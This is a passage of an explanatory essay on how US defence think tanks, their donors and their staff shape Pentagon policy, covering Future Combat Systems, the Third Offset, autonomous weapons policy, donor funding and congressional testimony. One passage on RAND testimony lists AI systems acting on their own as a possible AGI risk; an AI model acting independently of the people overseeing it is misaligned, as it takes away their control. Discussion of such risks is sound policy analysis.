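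Chinese officers also read Marshall. General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, called him "our great hero" and said, "We translated every word he wrote." CSBA later proposed AirSea Battle to counter the weapons China was building. It is hard to tell how much American writing encouraged the Chinese build-up, because the Gulf War had already given China a strong reason to study precision weapons.

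### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems (FCS), which entered full development in 2003, was the Army's attempt to buy a force of this kind and the largest acquisition programme it had ever planned. The design linked 18 kinds of vehicle, drone, robot, sensor and munition through a wireless network, and the Army wanted enough to equip 15 brigades. Boeing helped both to define and to develop the systems. *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) lists the M-1 tank and the M-2 infantry fighting vehicle among the equipment FCS would replace.

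The design gave the vehicles less armour and relied on a network to show each crew where the enemy was, so that they could "see first, decide first, act first" and destroy the enemy from a distance. With less armour, the vehicles could weigh less than 20 tons, compared with more than 60 for an M-1 tank, and be light enough for a C-130 transport plane.

The Army had explored these ideas in war games since 1997, usually set in an imagined future between 2015 and 2025. RAND found that the games were meant to raise problems for discussion, but that their sponsors were sometimes tempted to treat them as proof. The games also made many assumptions. In one concept, hundreds of aircraft that could take off vertically would carry armoured vehicles behind enemy lines. As the vehicles grew heavier, the concept came to require an aircraft that could lift about 30 tons vertically, compared with about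 5 for the Marine Corps V-22. No suitable aircraft existed, so the Army used the C-130 as a stand-in when it set the vehicles' weight limit.

In June 2002 military transport engineers warned that the limit was too high even for the C-130, because a 19-ton load would severely restrict the plane's range in hot or mountainous places. That August, after studying how much weight older combat vehicles had gained, they advised planning for growth of 25 per cent. With that growth, a C-130 carrying a vehicle that started at 19 tons would have a range of zero. The Army settled on 19 tons anyway. By April 2003 the contractors' own estimates started at 22.5 tons.

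Finding the enemy was an even bigger problem. In 2005 reviewers at the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that the Army seemed to assume a network able to spot tank columns could also spot insurgents among civilians. The Army's requirements staff replied that the review covered only the most important requirements, and denied assuming the network would find every threat. Army planners had written in 2002 that future enemies would mix with local people and attack from close by, but they designed the force for large conventional wars and expected it to cope with everything else.

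Paul Francis of the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, told the Senate in June 2009 that the programme had been too immature to start. Only 40 per cent of its critical technologies were close to maturity when full development began, although Pentagon policy required all of them to be mature (Francis 2009, *Defense Acquisitions*). Six years later the Army had spent about 60 per cent of its planned development money and had reached only the preliminary design. Nobody had yet shown that the network, or the concept as a whole, would work.

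| | Plan in 2003 | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of manned vehicles | 19 tons | 29 tons | Francis |
| Software, lines of code | 33 million | over 114 million | Francis |
| Total cost, in 2003 dollars | $77.8 billion | $113.2 billion | RAND |
| First full brigade ready | December 2012 | August 2017 | RAND |

The Army caused some of the extra cost by changing how many systems it funded. It funded 14 of the 18 in 2003, added the other four in 2004, and went back to 14 in 2007. Equipping one brigade would have cost about $8 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade.

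In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced he would cancel the vehicles. He said their design did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the plan had no place for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. He also disliked the contractor's fees. The Pentagon formally ended the whole programme in June, after spending about $14 billion on it.

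Marshall's office is partly responsible, because the idea of trading armour for information appeared in Krepinevich's 1992 assessment. The Army is responsible for most of the rest. Krepinevich had called for gradual change and experiment, but the Army tried to develop a new way of fighting, new technology and a complete brigade in about five and a half years. In July 2009 Krepinevich co-wrote a CSBA paper complaining that the programme did not suit the wars America was fighting or was likely to fight.

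The office outlasted Future Combat Systems by sixteen years. On March 13, 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff into other jobs and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He also asked for a plan to rebuild it to match his priorities. Republican critics had accused the office of paying for work unrelated to its mission, and Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year, as Fox News (2025) reported. Krepinevich, who had made his name there, replied that the office had seen China as a future military rival in the 1990s, when few others in Washington did. The critics' complaints about cost did not address his argument. Marshall had protected unfashionable research from the armed services for four decades, but the office still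 depended on each new defence secretary tolerating it.

### What donors give

American law does not require think tanks to name their donors. The fullest public count comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that has a stake in the figures because it advocates military restraint and wants to expose the dangers of what it calls an "overly militarized" foreign policy. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* describes the method.

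The original study covered 50 prominent think tanks, starting from a published ranking and replacing foreign institutes with American ones that work on foreign policy. It used their annual reports and donor lists, and counted only disclosed money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. Where a think tank gave only a range, such as $50,000 to $100,000, the study used the lower figure. The 2024 update covers 75 think tanks and comes from the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*.

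| | 2019–2023 (50 think tanks) | 2024 (75 think tanks) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | over $110 million | over $25 million |
| Largest foreign donor | United Arab Emirates, $16.7 million | Canada, $4.4 million |
| Pentagon contractors | over $34.7 million | $7 million |
| Largest contractor donor | Northrop Grumman, $5.6 million | Northrop Grumman, $1.1 million |
| Largest recipient of contractor money | Atlantic Council, $10.2 million | Atlantic Council, $2.5 million |
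| Think tanks that disclose no donors | 36 per cent | about 40 per cent |

Funding in the first period averaged about $22 million a year from foreign governments and $7 million a year from contractors. The 2024 totals are about the same or slightly higher, even though the update covers 25 more think tanks.

These are all minimum figures. A think tank that discloses no funding counts as zero in the total. The Council on Foreign Relations puts every corporate member that gives $100,000 or more into one band, so a gift of $10 million would count as $100,000. In 2023 the 50 think tanks also listed at least $14 million from anonymous donors.

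The "contractor" category is broader than it sounds. It includes the consultants McKinsey and Deloitte, the drug company Merck, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government and was the second-largest contractor donor in 2024. Many of these have no particular interest in whether the Pentagon buys a new missile. The count probably understates how much contractors give, and it also makes some of that money look more closely tied to arms sales than it is.

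Contractors give think tanks small sums by Washington standards. The Council on Foreign Relations alone took in $107 million in 2023, three times what the tracker found from contractors to all 50 think tanks in five years. But about 60 per cent of the contractors' money went to the Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and CSIS, which all work on defence. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for an analyst to spend a year or two on one subject.

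The US government gave at least $1.49 billion over the five years, far more than foreign governments did, but more than $1.4 billion of that went to RAND. The rest was less than foreign governments gave.

### Whether the money changes the advice

The Quincy researchers wrote in their first report that none of their data implied causation. Quincy was less careful when it announced the 2024 figures, after the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. It suggested that the findings "might explain why so many of these institutions backed" the war. Yet three of the institutes it criticised by name, AEI, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, disclose no donors, so the tracker cannot link their views to any donor. AEI and the Washington Institute also have policies against accepting foreign government money.

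Think tanks could end up agreeing with their donors in at least three ways. Donors may get think tanks to change their findings. They may pay people who already agree with them. Or they may pay for some subjects and not others, so that experts on the unfunded subjects find other work. All three would produce the same agreement, so a list of donations can't show which of them occurred.

Evidence that donors change findings has to come from drafts, emails or people who were there. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates wanted to buy armed drones, but an international agreement on missile technology was an obstacle. CNAS took $250,000 to write a private study of whether the country should join the agreement. Michèle Flournoy, who then ran CNAS, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and wrote, "Please let us know whether this is what you had in mind." The ambassador later said that the finished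 study would "help push the debate in the right direction". The emails show that the client chose the question and liked the answer, but not that CNAS would have reached a different answer on its own, or that the study led Washington to announce drone sales to the Emirates in August 2020, under a different president.

A second set of leaked emails shows that the Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. At the Center for American Progress, which had received more than $500,000 a year from the Emirates, staff drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The centre dropped that demand after an exchange with its own national security experts. No donor appears to have asked for the change,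 so it may have been self-censorship or an ordinary disagreement among colleagues.

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked for self-censorship by interviewing dozens of think tank staff and grant managers who worked on nuclear weapons. A grant manager told them that recipients know they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". A former analyst said that "what we were producing was not research, it was a kind of propaganda". These interviews are the best evidence that funding affects what researchers write, because they include people on both sides of the grant. But they cover only people who agreed to talk, and they can't show how common the practice is.

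Selection is easier to see in government than among private donors. Marshall suspected the answer before he commissioned the study, and Charles Colson was looking for a conservative institute when he picked AEI. To detect selection among today's donors, a researcher would need to compare an analyst's writing before and after the first grant. If the views were the same, the donor probably chose them rather than created them. The Quincy figures cover only money, so they can't be used for that comparison. Dropping a critic is also both selection and pressure, because other critics may then keep quiet for fear of losing their next grant.

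It is plausible that funding crowds out some subjects, but hard to prove. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that large funders affect "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive". However, all 45 think tanks in their sample took money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons deployed, so they had no think tanks without such funding for comparison. Marshall's office gives a clearer example of money making a subject grow. It paid for panels, helped with a conference and supported a circle of analysts, and within a few years much of the American defence world was discussing a revolution in military affairs. It is unclear from this account which subjects those analysts would have studied otherwise.

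Think tanks reply that they have rules against interference. Barry Pavel, then at the Atlantic Council, said the council passes donors' comments to the authors, who decide what to do with them. Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously, but it sometimes lets foundations and individuals do so. RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. Many of the think tanks that disclose nothing also told the Quincy researchers that their scholars have complete intellectual freedom, which outsiders cannot check.

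RAND's dependence on the Pentagon tests its independence more than its policy on contractors does. Its history of Future Combat Systems is a good sign, because the Army paid for it and RAND still detailed ignored warnings and untested assumptions. But the Army asked for the history in 2010, when it no longer had the programme to defend. RAND's overall verdict was also kind to the Army, judging its intentions "largely correct" and blaming the execution.

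The Heritage Foundation may offer a better way to test the effect of donors. It used to accept money from defence companies but now refuses it, to avoid what its spokesman called "even the perception of influence". Researchers could compare what its analysts wrote about particular weapons before and after the change. Since Heritage may have changed its views for other reasons, they would also need to track a similar think tank that kept taking the money.

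## How staff carry ideas into government

Little's study of three presidencies traced most think tank influence to people who moved between think tanks and government. RAND economists had made that move in 1961, when Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, appointed Charles Hitch, head of RAND's economics division, as the Pentagon's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, worked under Hitch and built a systems analysis staff.

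They brought a budgeting method with them. Until then each service had drawn up its own budget, sorted by what the money bought, such as pay, construction or equipment. Hitch sorted spending by purpose. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Polaris submarines now appeared under the same heading as the bombers, so officials could compare how cheaply each would destroy a given set of targets. Wohlstetter's team had compared air bases in the same way. Hitch's system, the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, also projected costs several years ahead.

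This idea is unusually easy to trace. Hitch and Roland McKean set out the approach in a 1960 RAND book, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, and a year later Hitch was running the Pentagon's budget. President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the system in 1965. Most gave it up within a few years, but the Pentagon kept a version for more than sixty years.

Hitch and Enthoven brought a method of comparing weapons to the Pentagon, and anyone who doubted a result could check the arithmetic. Half a century later, Robert Work brought a forecast, which is much harder to check.

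### Robert Work and *20YY*

Work spent 27 years in the Marine Corps, mostly as an artillery officer, and then joined CSBA, the think tank that Krepinevich had built around the revolution in military affairs. He was under secretary of the Navy in Barack Obama's first term, and in 2013 he became chief executive of CNAS, another defence think tank. Shawn Brimley, a former White House planner, was its director of studies. In January the two men published *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014), which told American planners to prepare for wars in which unmanned and autonomous systems would play central roles on every side.

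Since the Cold War the United States had had a near monopoly on guided weapons and on battle networks, which link sensors, commanders and weapons. Both were now spreading to other states and armed groups, so every military operation would become deadlier and more expensive. The rising cost of troops and of crewed aircraft and ships would also leave America with a smaller force. Work and Brimley concluded that planners would increasingly turn to robots, which would act with growing independence. Civilian companies would drive much of the technology, so other countries could get ahead of "the much bigger and slow-moving U.S. defense bureaucracy". They called for research, experiments and new operational concepts.

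The forecast was speculative because, although drones already existed, nobody had fought a war between major powers with autonomous ones. Work and Brimley also had to assume that rivals would build such forces and use them well.

On May 1, 2014, Work became deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest post. By November he was leading what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The name reflected the view that the United States had twice relied on technology to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with guided weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Work argued that Russia and China had caught up in guided weapons, so America needed a third technological advantage.

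He described the strategy's priorities at a Brookings event in December 2016. Readers can compare the transcript, *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), with what he had written before taking office. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (2016), an article by a Navy captain, Sadler, lists similar priorities.

| | *20YY*, January 2014 | Third Offset, as described in 2016 |
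|---|---|---|
| The problem | Guided weapons and battle networks are spreading to many opponents | Russia and China have reached rough parity in both |
| The main technology | Unmanned and autonomous systems | AI and autonomy throughout the battle network |
| Role of robots | Central to combat, and increasingly autonomous | Robots working in teams with people, and better autonomous weapons |
| Role of people | A smaller force, because people and crewed systems cost so much | Machines that help people decide, and equipment such as exoskeletons |
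| Where the technology comes from | Largely civilian companies | Largely civilian companies, through new Pentagon offices |

The two address the same problem with much the same solution, and differ most in emphasis. By 2016 Work talked mostly about machines helping people, and the first of his five priorities was learning machines, meaning software that improves with data.

Work attributed that choice to the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. When he asked the board how to improve American battle networks, its members told him that the country had to dominate the competition in AI and autonomy. Work was already interested in robots, having published *20YY* before he asked, but the board gave him an endorsement with more official standing than a think tank's. The board had published a study of autonomy in July 2012, so the subject was already familiar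 inside the Pentagon when Work and Brimley wrote about it.

### What Work set up

*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), which RAND wrote for the Pentagon's Joint History and Research Office, is the fullest account of the strategy. Robert Work began by briefing the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel. On November 15, 2014, Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative and put Work in charge. Work later thought he should have kept that dull name, because "Third Offset" attracted more opposition.

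Robert Work ran the effort through two committees. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies every three months. A group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, nicknamed the Breakfast Club, met twice a month to prepare for the panel. Work also created a fund for war games. Services that wanted money from it had to post their preliminary findings in a shared archive, because they had mostly kept their results to themselves until then.

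Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in 2015, set up an office in Silicon Valley called Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, to buy from technology companies that seldom sold to the Pentagon. In April 2017 Work launched Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone footage from Iraq and Syria. It became the strategy's best-known product, but it damaged the relationship with Silicon Valley that the strategy was meant to build. Google employees protested against their company's part in it, and Google became reluctant to continue.

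Many officers expected to outlast the initiative. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that people thought they had heard it before, under the names "transformation" and "revolution in military affairs". By one participant's estimate, a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the idea at first, a third were curious sceptics, and the rest came because they were ordered to. The services feared that paying for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, who worked on the Navy's budget, said the Navy accepted the argument but could not redesign the fleet unless it was willing to "stop doing something".

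Sadler reports that the 2017 budget proposal included $18 billion for the strategy over five years. The first year's share was $3.6 billion, less than 1 per cent of the defence budget. Much of the money paid for demonstrations, and Work admitted at Brookings that "we don't have the tails in our budget to sustain them". He said he had left out that funding on purpose, so that the next administration could choose which demonstrations to continue.

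Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the senior panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018. DIUx and Maven both survived. Shanahan made DIUx permanent that August and dropped "Experimental" from its name. One participant believed that Shanahan's briefing on Maven led to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

Gentile and colleagues found the Third Offset's largest effect in the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Its drafters declared that competition between states had replaced terrorism as America's main security concern, and they called China a strategic competitor, language the White House had resisted in 2014. The historians judged the Third Offset a success in changing how officials thought, but said it was too early to know whether it had produced a military offset. By the end of their study, rivalry with China and Russia had become official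 policy, though the robots had been through some demonstrations and had a small budget.

Gentile and colleagues admitted that they could not show a direct link between Work's efforts and the 2018 strategy, and that the change might have happened anyway. There are good reasons to think it would have, since Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, China was building islands in the South China Sea, and Donald Trump had campaigned on confronting China. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset and were proud of it. The historians interviewed Christine Wormuth as a member of the senior panel, but by then she was also the RAND programme director overseeing their work. Elbridge Colby, who led the drafting of the 2018 strategy, was only partly an outsider, because he had written about nuclear weapons in the Third Offset as a fellow at CNAS. He gave the strongest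 testimony from outside the project, telling the historians that the Pentagon "could not have had" the strategy without the Third Offset.

### Where the forecast came from

CNAS has claimed credit for the Third Offset strategy. In the foreword to *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018), CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy calls *20YY* the strategy's "intellectual foundation". Brimley had died that January, and Flournoy was writing partly in tribute to him, so the phrase is not a historian's judgment.

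The timing supports the claim well. Work and Brimley published their report a little over three months before Work took office and almost ten months before Hagel's announcement. The themes also match closely, and Work had co-written the report himself, so he did not need to learn the idea from it. He told the RAND historians that his year at CNAS gave him the distance from the Pentagon he needed to think.

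The claim's weakest point is that the idea may have had another source. Later in the same volume, Brimley and colleagues trace the idea to a 1993 paper that Michael Vickers wrote for Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment. Vickers argued that guided weapons and battle networks would spread, and that American planners should work out how to fight an enemy who also had them. His paper led to a series of war games called 20XX, which CSBA ran with Marshall's office in the late 1990s. The imaginary enemy was a "large peer competitor" modelled on a rising China, and the games made heavy use of unmanned vehicles with some autonomy.

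Work arrived at CSBA soon afterwards and studied the games. He co-wrote papers there in 2007 and 2008 supporting unmanned combat aircraft on carriers. At his Senate hearing for the Navy job, he said the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies". The title *20YY* echoes the name of the games. Work credits the word "offset" to Paul Kaminski, who had helped to develop stealth aircraft in the 1970s. Kaminski told the story of the earlier offsets in a video posted on January 22, 2014, the day CNAS published *20YY*.

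The forecast began as a study for the government, and one think tank developed it with Marshall's money. Work then took it to the Navy, refined it at another think tank and brought it back to the Pentagon. Vickers was already there as under secretary for intelligence, and Work consulted him, among others, in 2014. CNAS gave Work a platform and some time to write, but the ideas he built on were at least twenty years old.

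The history of offsets persuaded people as much as the forecast did. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who supported Work, called that history a "myth" that gave people permission to think differently. Gentile and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, so nobody can know whether the first two offsets would have worked in battle. Work nonetheless used them to argue that his audience should fund a third.

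### From the Pentagon to CNAS

Paul Scharre moved in the opposite direction, from government to a think tank. A former Army Ranger, he worked in the office of the secretary of defense from 2008 to 2013, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary signed it in November 2012.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack. The Pentagon revised the directive in January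 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, though many people have read it as doing one or the other. Scharre often had to explain this after he joined CNAS, where he directed a programme named after *20YY*. He set out the reasoning at length in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

Work's statements show why outsiders needed the explanation. At Brookings he promised that a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force. A few minutes later he described sending an autonomous weapon to find an enemy fleet with a prioritized list of seven kinds of target, and letting it hit whichever it found. He considered the human to be in control because the human had written the list. The directive is consistent with both statements, since "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons.

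Scharre's move gave the public a reliable guide to a policy that officials seldom discussed in detail. It also meant that a leading independent commentator on the directive had helped draft it and could be expected to find its approach reasonable. Any think tank that hired him for his knowledge of the policy would also be hiring someone with a stake in it, because both came from the same job.

### Rules for borrowed staff and former officials

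Work resigned from CNAS when he joined the Pentagon, but some experts enter government without leaving their employers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and other eligible non-profits. A think tank qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice or teaching to governments or universities.

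An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually called an IPA, lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The person must normally have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days. Under the most common arrangement, they stay on that employer's payroll, and the agency repays all, some or none of their salary, as the two organisations agree. They can do much the same work as a civil servant and must follow federal conflict-of-interest laws, which bar them from matters that would affect the home employer's finances unless the agency grants a waiver.

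Fellowships also move people between government and outside organisations. Since 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress, and later in federal agencies as well, usually for a year at a time. Scientific societies pay for many of the fellows in Congress. The armed services have also sent officers to think tanks for a year. More recently, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed AI specialists in government as fellows, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of AI and rivalry with China, joined the White House. Jason Matheny left the White House in 2022 to lead RAND.

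Other rules apply after officials leave government. They may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, in which they were personally and substantially involved. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old department to influence it on someone else's behalf. The defence law for 2018 added a ban on lobbying the Pentagon, lasting two years for the most senior officers and equivalent civilians and one year for lower-ranking generals and admirals.

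These cooling-off rules restrict contact with officials but leave former officials free to take most jobs. Work joined the board of Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, the month after he left the Pentagon. For a year, new officials face a similar restriction on contracts, grants and lawsuits that involve a former employer, but not on general policy. No rule stopped Work from promoting his own think tank report as a strategy. Such a rule would be strange, because presidents appoint people partly for their views, but the existing rules do not test whether those views are right.

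### Rhombus Power

Access can also help sell a capability claim that nobody has properly checked. Rhombus Power, a California company, sells AI software that it says can predict military events. It told customers that it had forecast North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border. Its main example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the software had predicted the attack "months in advance almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defence minister that it had been accurate to within 12 hours.

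*How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, draws on emails, military assessments and the accounts of former employees and officials. It reports that the firm, Rhombus, often failed to deliver what it advertised. About a dozen well-known national security figures had lent their names to the company, and former generals made introductions for Roy and praised his products. Military officials warned Roy and other Rhombus staff several times to stop going around the official contracting channels. Staff in at least one command believed the company was using its friendships with senior leaders to cover up the product's failures.

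Flournoy advised Rhombus. She had left the Pentagon in 2012 and later co-founded WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that keeps its client list confidential. She told The Intercept (2018) that WestExec helped technology firms "trying to figure out how to sell in the public sector space". In 2023 she wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Rhombus was helping warn American authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. When Rhombus wanted money from Special Operations Command, Roy asked her to help and suggested she speak to the commander directly. Critics call this kind of work "shadow lobbying". Kyle Rempfer, who led the investigation, said in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands on its ability* (2026) that the idea of a strategic adviser is "not as terrifying" to a government official.

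A former vice president sued Rhombus in the summer of 2026, alleging that it had mishandled classified information to make its products for foreign customers look better than they were. Rhombus disputes the allegations and says an outside law firm investigated and found nothing to support them. The lawsuit is not evidence that they are true. The emails show that the company went to Flournoy when a deal was in trouble, but not that anyone paid for a product because of her.

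Even if Roy's account of the Ukraine forecast is accurate, it would prove little. American intelligence officials had been warning publicly about a Russian invasion for weeks before it happened, and a system that issues many warnings will sometimes be right. A fair test would need every forecast the software made, with its date, so that a buyer could count the false alarms and missed attacks. Rhombus instead offered selected successes. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*, visitors to the company's booth at one event could watch case studies of its predictions on virtual-reality headsets. Rhombus has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, although the Pentagon may spend much less.

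### Why governments hire outsiders

Governments have good reasons to bring in people from outside. Federal hiring is slow, and in 2026 the ordinary civil service pay scale stops just under $200,000, far less than a leading AI company pays a senior engineer. An IPA assignment avoids both problems for a few years. American presidents also fill about 4,000 political posts, and think tanks keep the experts of the party out of power employed and up to date. Without them, a new administration would depend more heavily on the career officials and contractors who built the existing programmes. Work's initiative is an example, since most of the services would have preferred to carry on as they were.

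DIUx is the best evidence in the RAND history for this defence. Its first director came from an Air Force laboratory, and the office struggled. In 2016 Carter replaced him with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company, and the office began to flourish, writing contracts in about 60 days. Shah's outside experience probably helped, but Carter also gave him a budget and a direct line to Carter's own office, which the first director had lacked.

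To guard against enthusiasm, including his own, Shah also refused to start a project unless a military customer would put money into it. When Navy SEALs wanted to protect the first person through a door, DIUx directed them to engineers who built a small drone that could enter a room and map it. The contract cost $1.5 million, and the SEALs could see for themselves whether the drone worked.

Buyers can't easily judge a forecast of war, because the war may be years away or never come. They need independent testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems, which makes it harder to be sure AI will work as promised.

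## How testimony, commissions and footnotes spread a claim

Officials usually first encounter a claim in a witness's testimony, a commission's recommendations or a newspaper, rather than in the think tank report where it started. Each new source adds to the claim's authority, even if nobody has checked it again. When nobody can test the technology yet, this authority may be most of the support the claim has.

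Typically, analysts first publish an estimate, often as a range, and explain their assumptions. When a congressional committee invites one of them to testify, the witness has about five minutes to speak and leaves most of the assumptions in the written statement. A commission may hear dozens of such witnesses and then write findings in its own name, with the analysts' names in the endnotes. Reporters put the finding in a headline without its conditions. Later, an official who needs a source cites the commission or the newspaper. To learn how sure the analysts were, a reader has to trace the claim back through all of these documents.

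A claim can lose detail as it spreads without anyone being dishonest, because everyone who passes it on has a good reason to shorten it and few have a reason to restore what was cut.

### Who testifies to Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, sorts 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types of employer. Federal officials made up about 25 per cent of the witnesses. Think tanks and universities together made up 8.45 per cent, slightly less than corporations. The study does not separate think tanks from universities, so it can't show how often CSIS or RAND testified. Their combined share has grown over the decades, but the number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

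Committees invite researchers more often when a hearing has no bill attached. Ban and colleagues think this is because members are still learning about the subject and have no position to defend. Claims about future technology have their best chance at such hearings, before members have decided what the problem is. Committees also turn to researchers more when the president belongs to the other party, because they trust the president's officials less.

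The three political scientists searched witnesses' testimony in House transcripts from ten Congresses, starting in 1997, for words that people use when they analyse something. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap was small, about 32 extra words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure doesn't capture the quality of the analysis, so a speculative forecast full of estimates would score well.

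Congress has fewer staff who can catch a weak forecast than it once did. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and new technologies. Afterwards, the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses, apparently because they needed expert staff to find them.

### RAND and "wonder weapons"

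A witness can repeat a speculative claim without dropping its conditions. On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee about the problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause for national security. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Mitre drew on a paper that he and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, had published the month before. It listed five possible problems. The first was that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not hit back. The others were gradual shifts in power between countries, amateurs making weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting on their own, and instability as governments reacted to one another.

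Mitre and Predd considered AGI plausible but its timing very uncertain. They contrasted it with nuclear fission, which gave physicists a technical route to a bomb in the late 1930s. Nobody has found an equally clear route from AI to a wonder weapon. They also warned that solving one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, if a country hurries to get the weapon first, a frightened rival may attack before that country succeeds.

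The testimony is partly a warning against a race, but it sounds like an argument for one when these conditions are left out. The conditions take several paragraphs to explain, so people who were not at the hearing are much more likely to encounter the two-word phrase "wonder weapons" than the conditions.

### Think tanks in the newspapers

A claim can also lose its context in the press, including who paid for the work. The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) counted mentions of 33 leading foreign policy think tanks in *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* articles about American military support for Ukraine from March 2022 to January 2023. It found 1,247 mentions. About 85 per cent were of think tanks that took money from the Pentagon or its contractors, and 12 per cent were of think tanks that did not. The rest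 were of think tanks that kept their donors secret.

The Quincy Institute found that newspapers were seven times as likely to cite a think tank with defence funding as one without, but most of the think tanks in the sample had such funding. The researchers could establish the funding of 27 of them, and 21 took defence money. If the newspapers had quoted all 27 equally often, about 78 per cent of the mentions would still have gone to those 21.

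The researchers also recorded only whether a think tank received defence money, not how much. The Carnegie Endowment, with 109 mentions, counts as defence-funded although it gets less than 1 per cent of its income from contractors. RAND, with 53, is also in that group; it refuses contractors' money but works for the Pentagon. Moving these two out would lower the group's share of mentions to 72 per cent. Human Rights Watch accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions of think tanks without defence money, and many people would not call it a think tank. The count is therefore weak evidence that defence money increases press attention.

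The study is better evidence of what newspapers leave out. The researchers read the ten latest mentions of each of the five most-quoted think tanks, and none of the articles disclosed defence funding. One CSIS report, *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, recommended a strategic reserve of munitions, which would mean large orders for arms makers. The *Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and *Defense News* all cited it without saying that CSIS takes money from those companies. CSIS lists its donors on its website, and names a report's funder when a donor has paid for that particular report. It paid for this one from general funds, so the report named no donor.

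Official documents use research selectively too. Alexander Furnas and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that documents from committees under Democratic control were 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific papers as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones, and the two sides had only 5 or 6 per cent of their cited papers in common. The study did not track citations of think tanks, and drafters may cite a paper only to support a decision already made. But the small overlap suggests a claim can become well established in one party in Congress without the other party looking at its source.

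### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for AGI went through most of these steps within a week. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members. It advises Congress, as the National Security Commission on AI did until 2021, but it can't pass laws or fund programmes.

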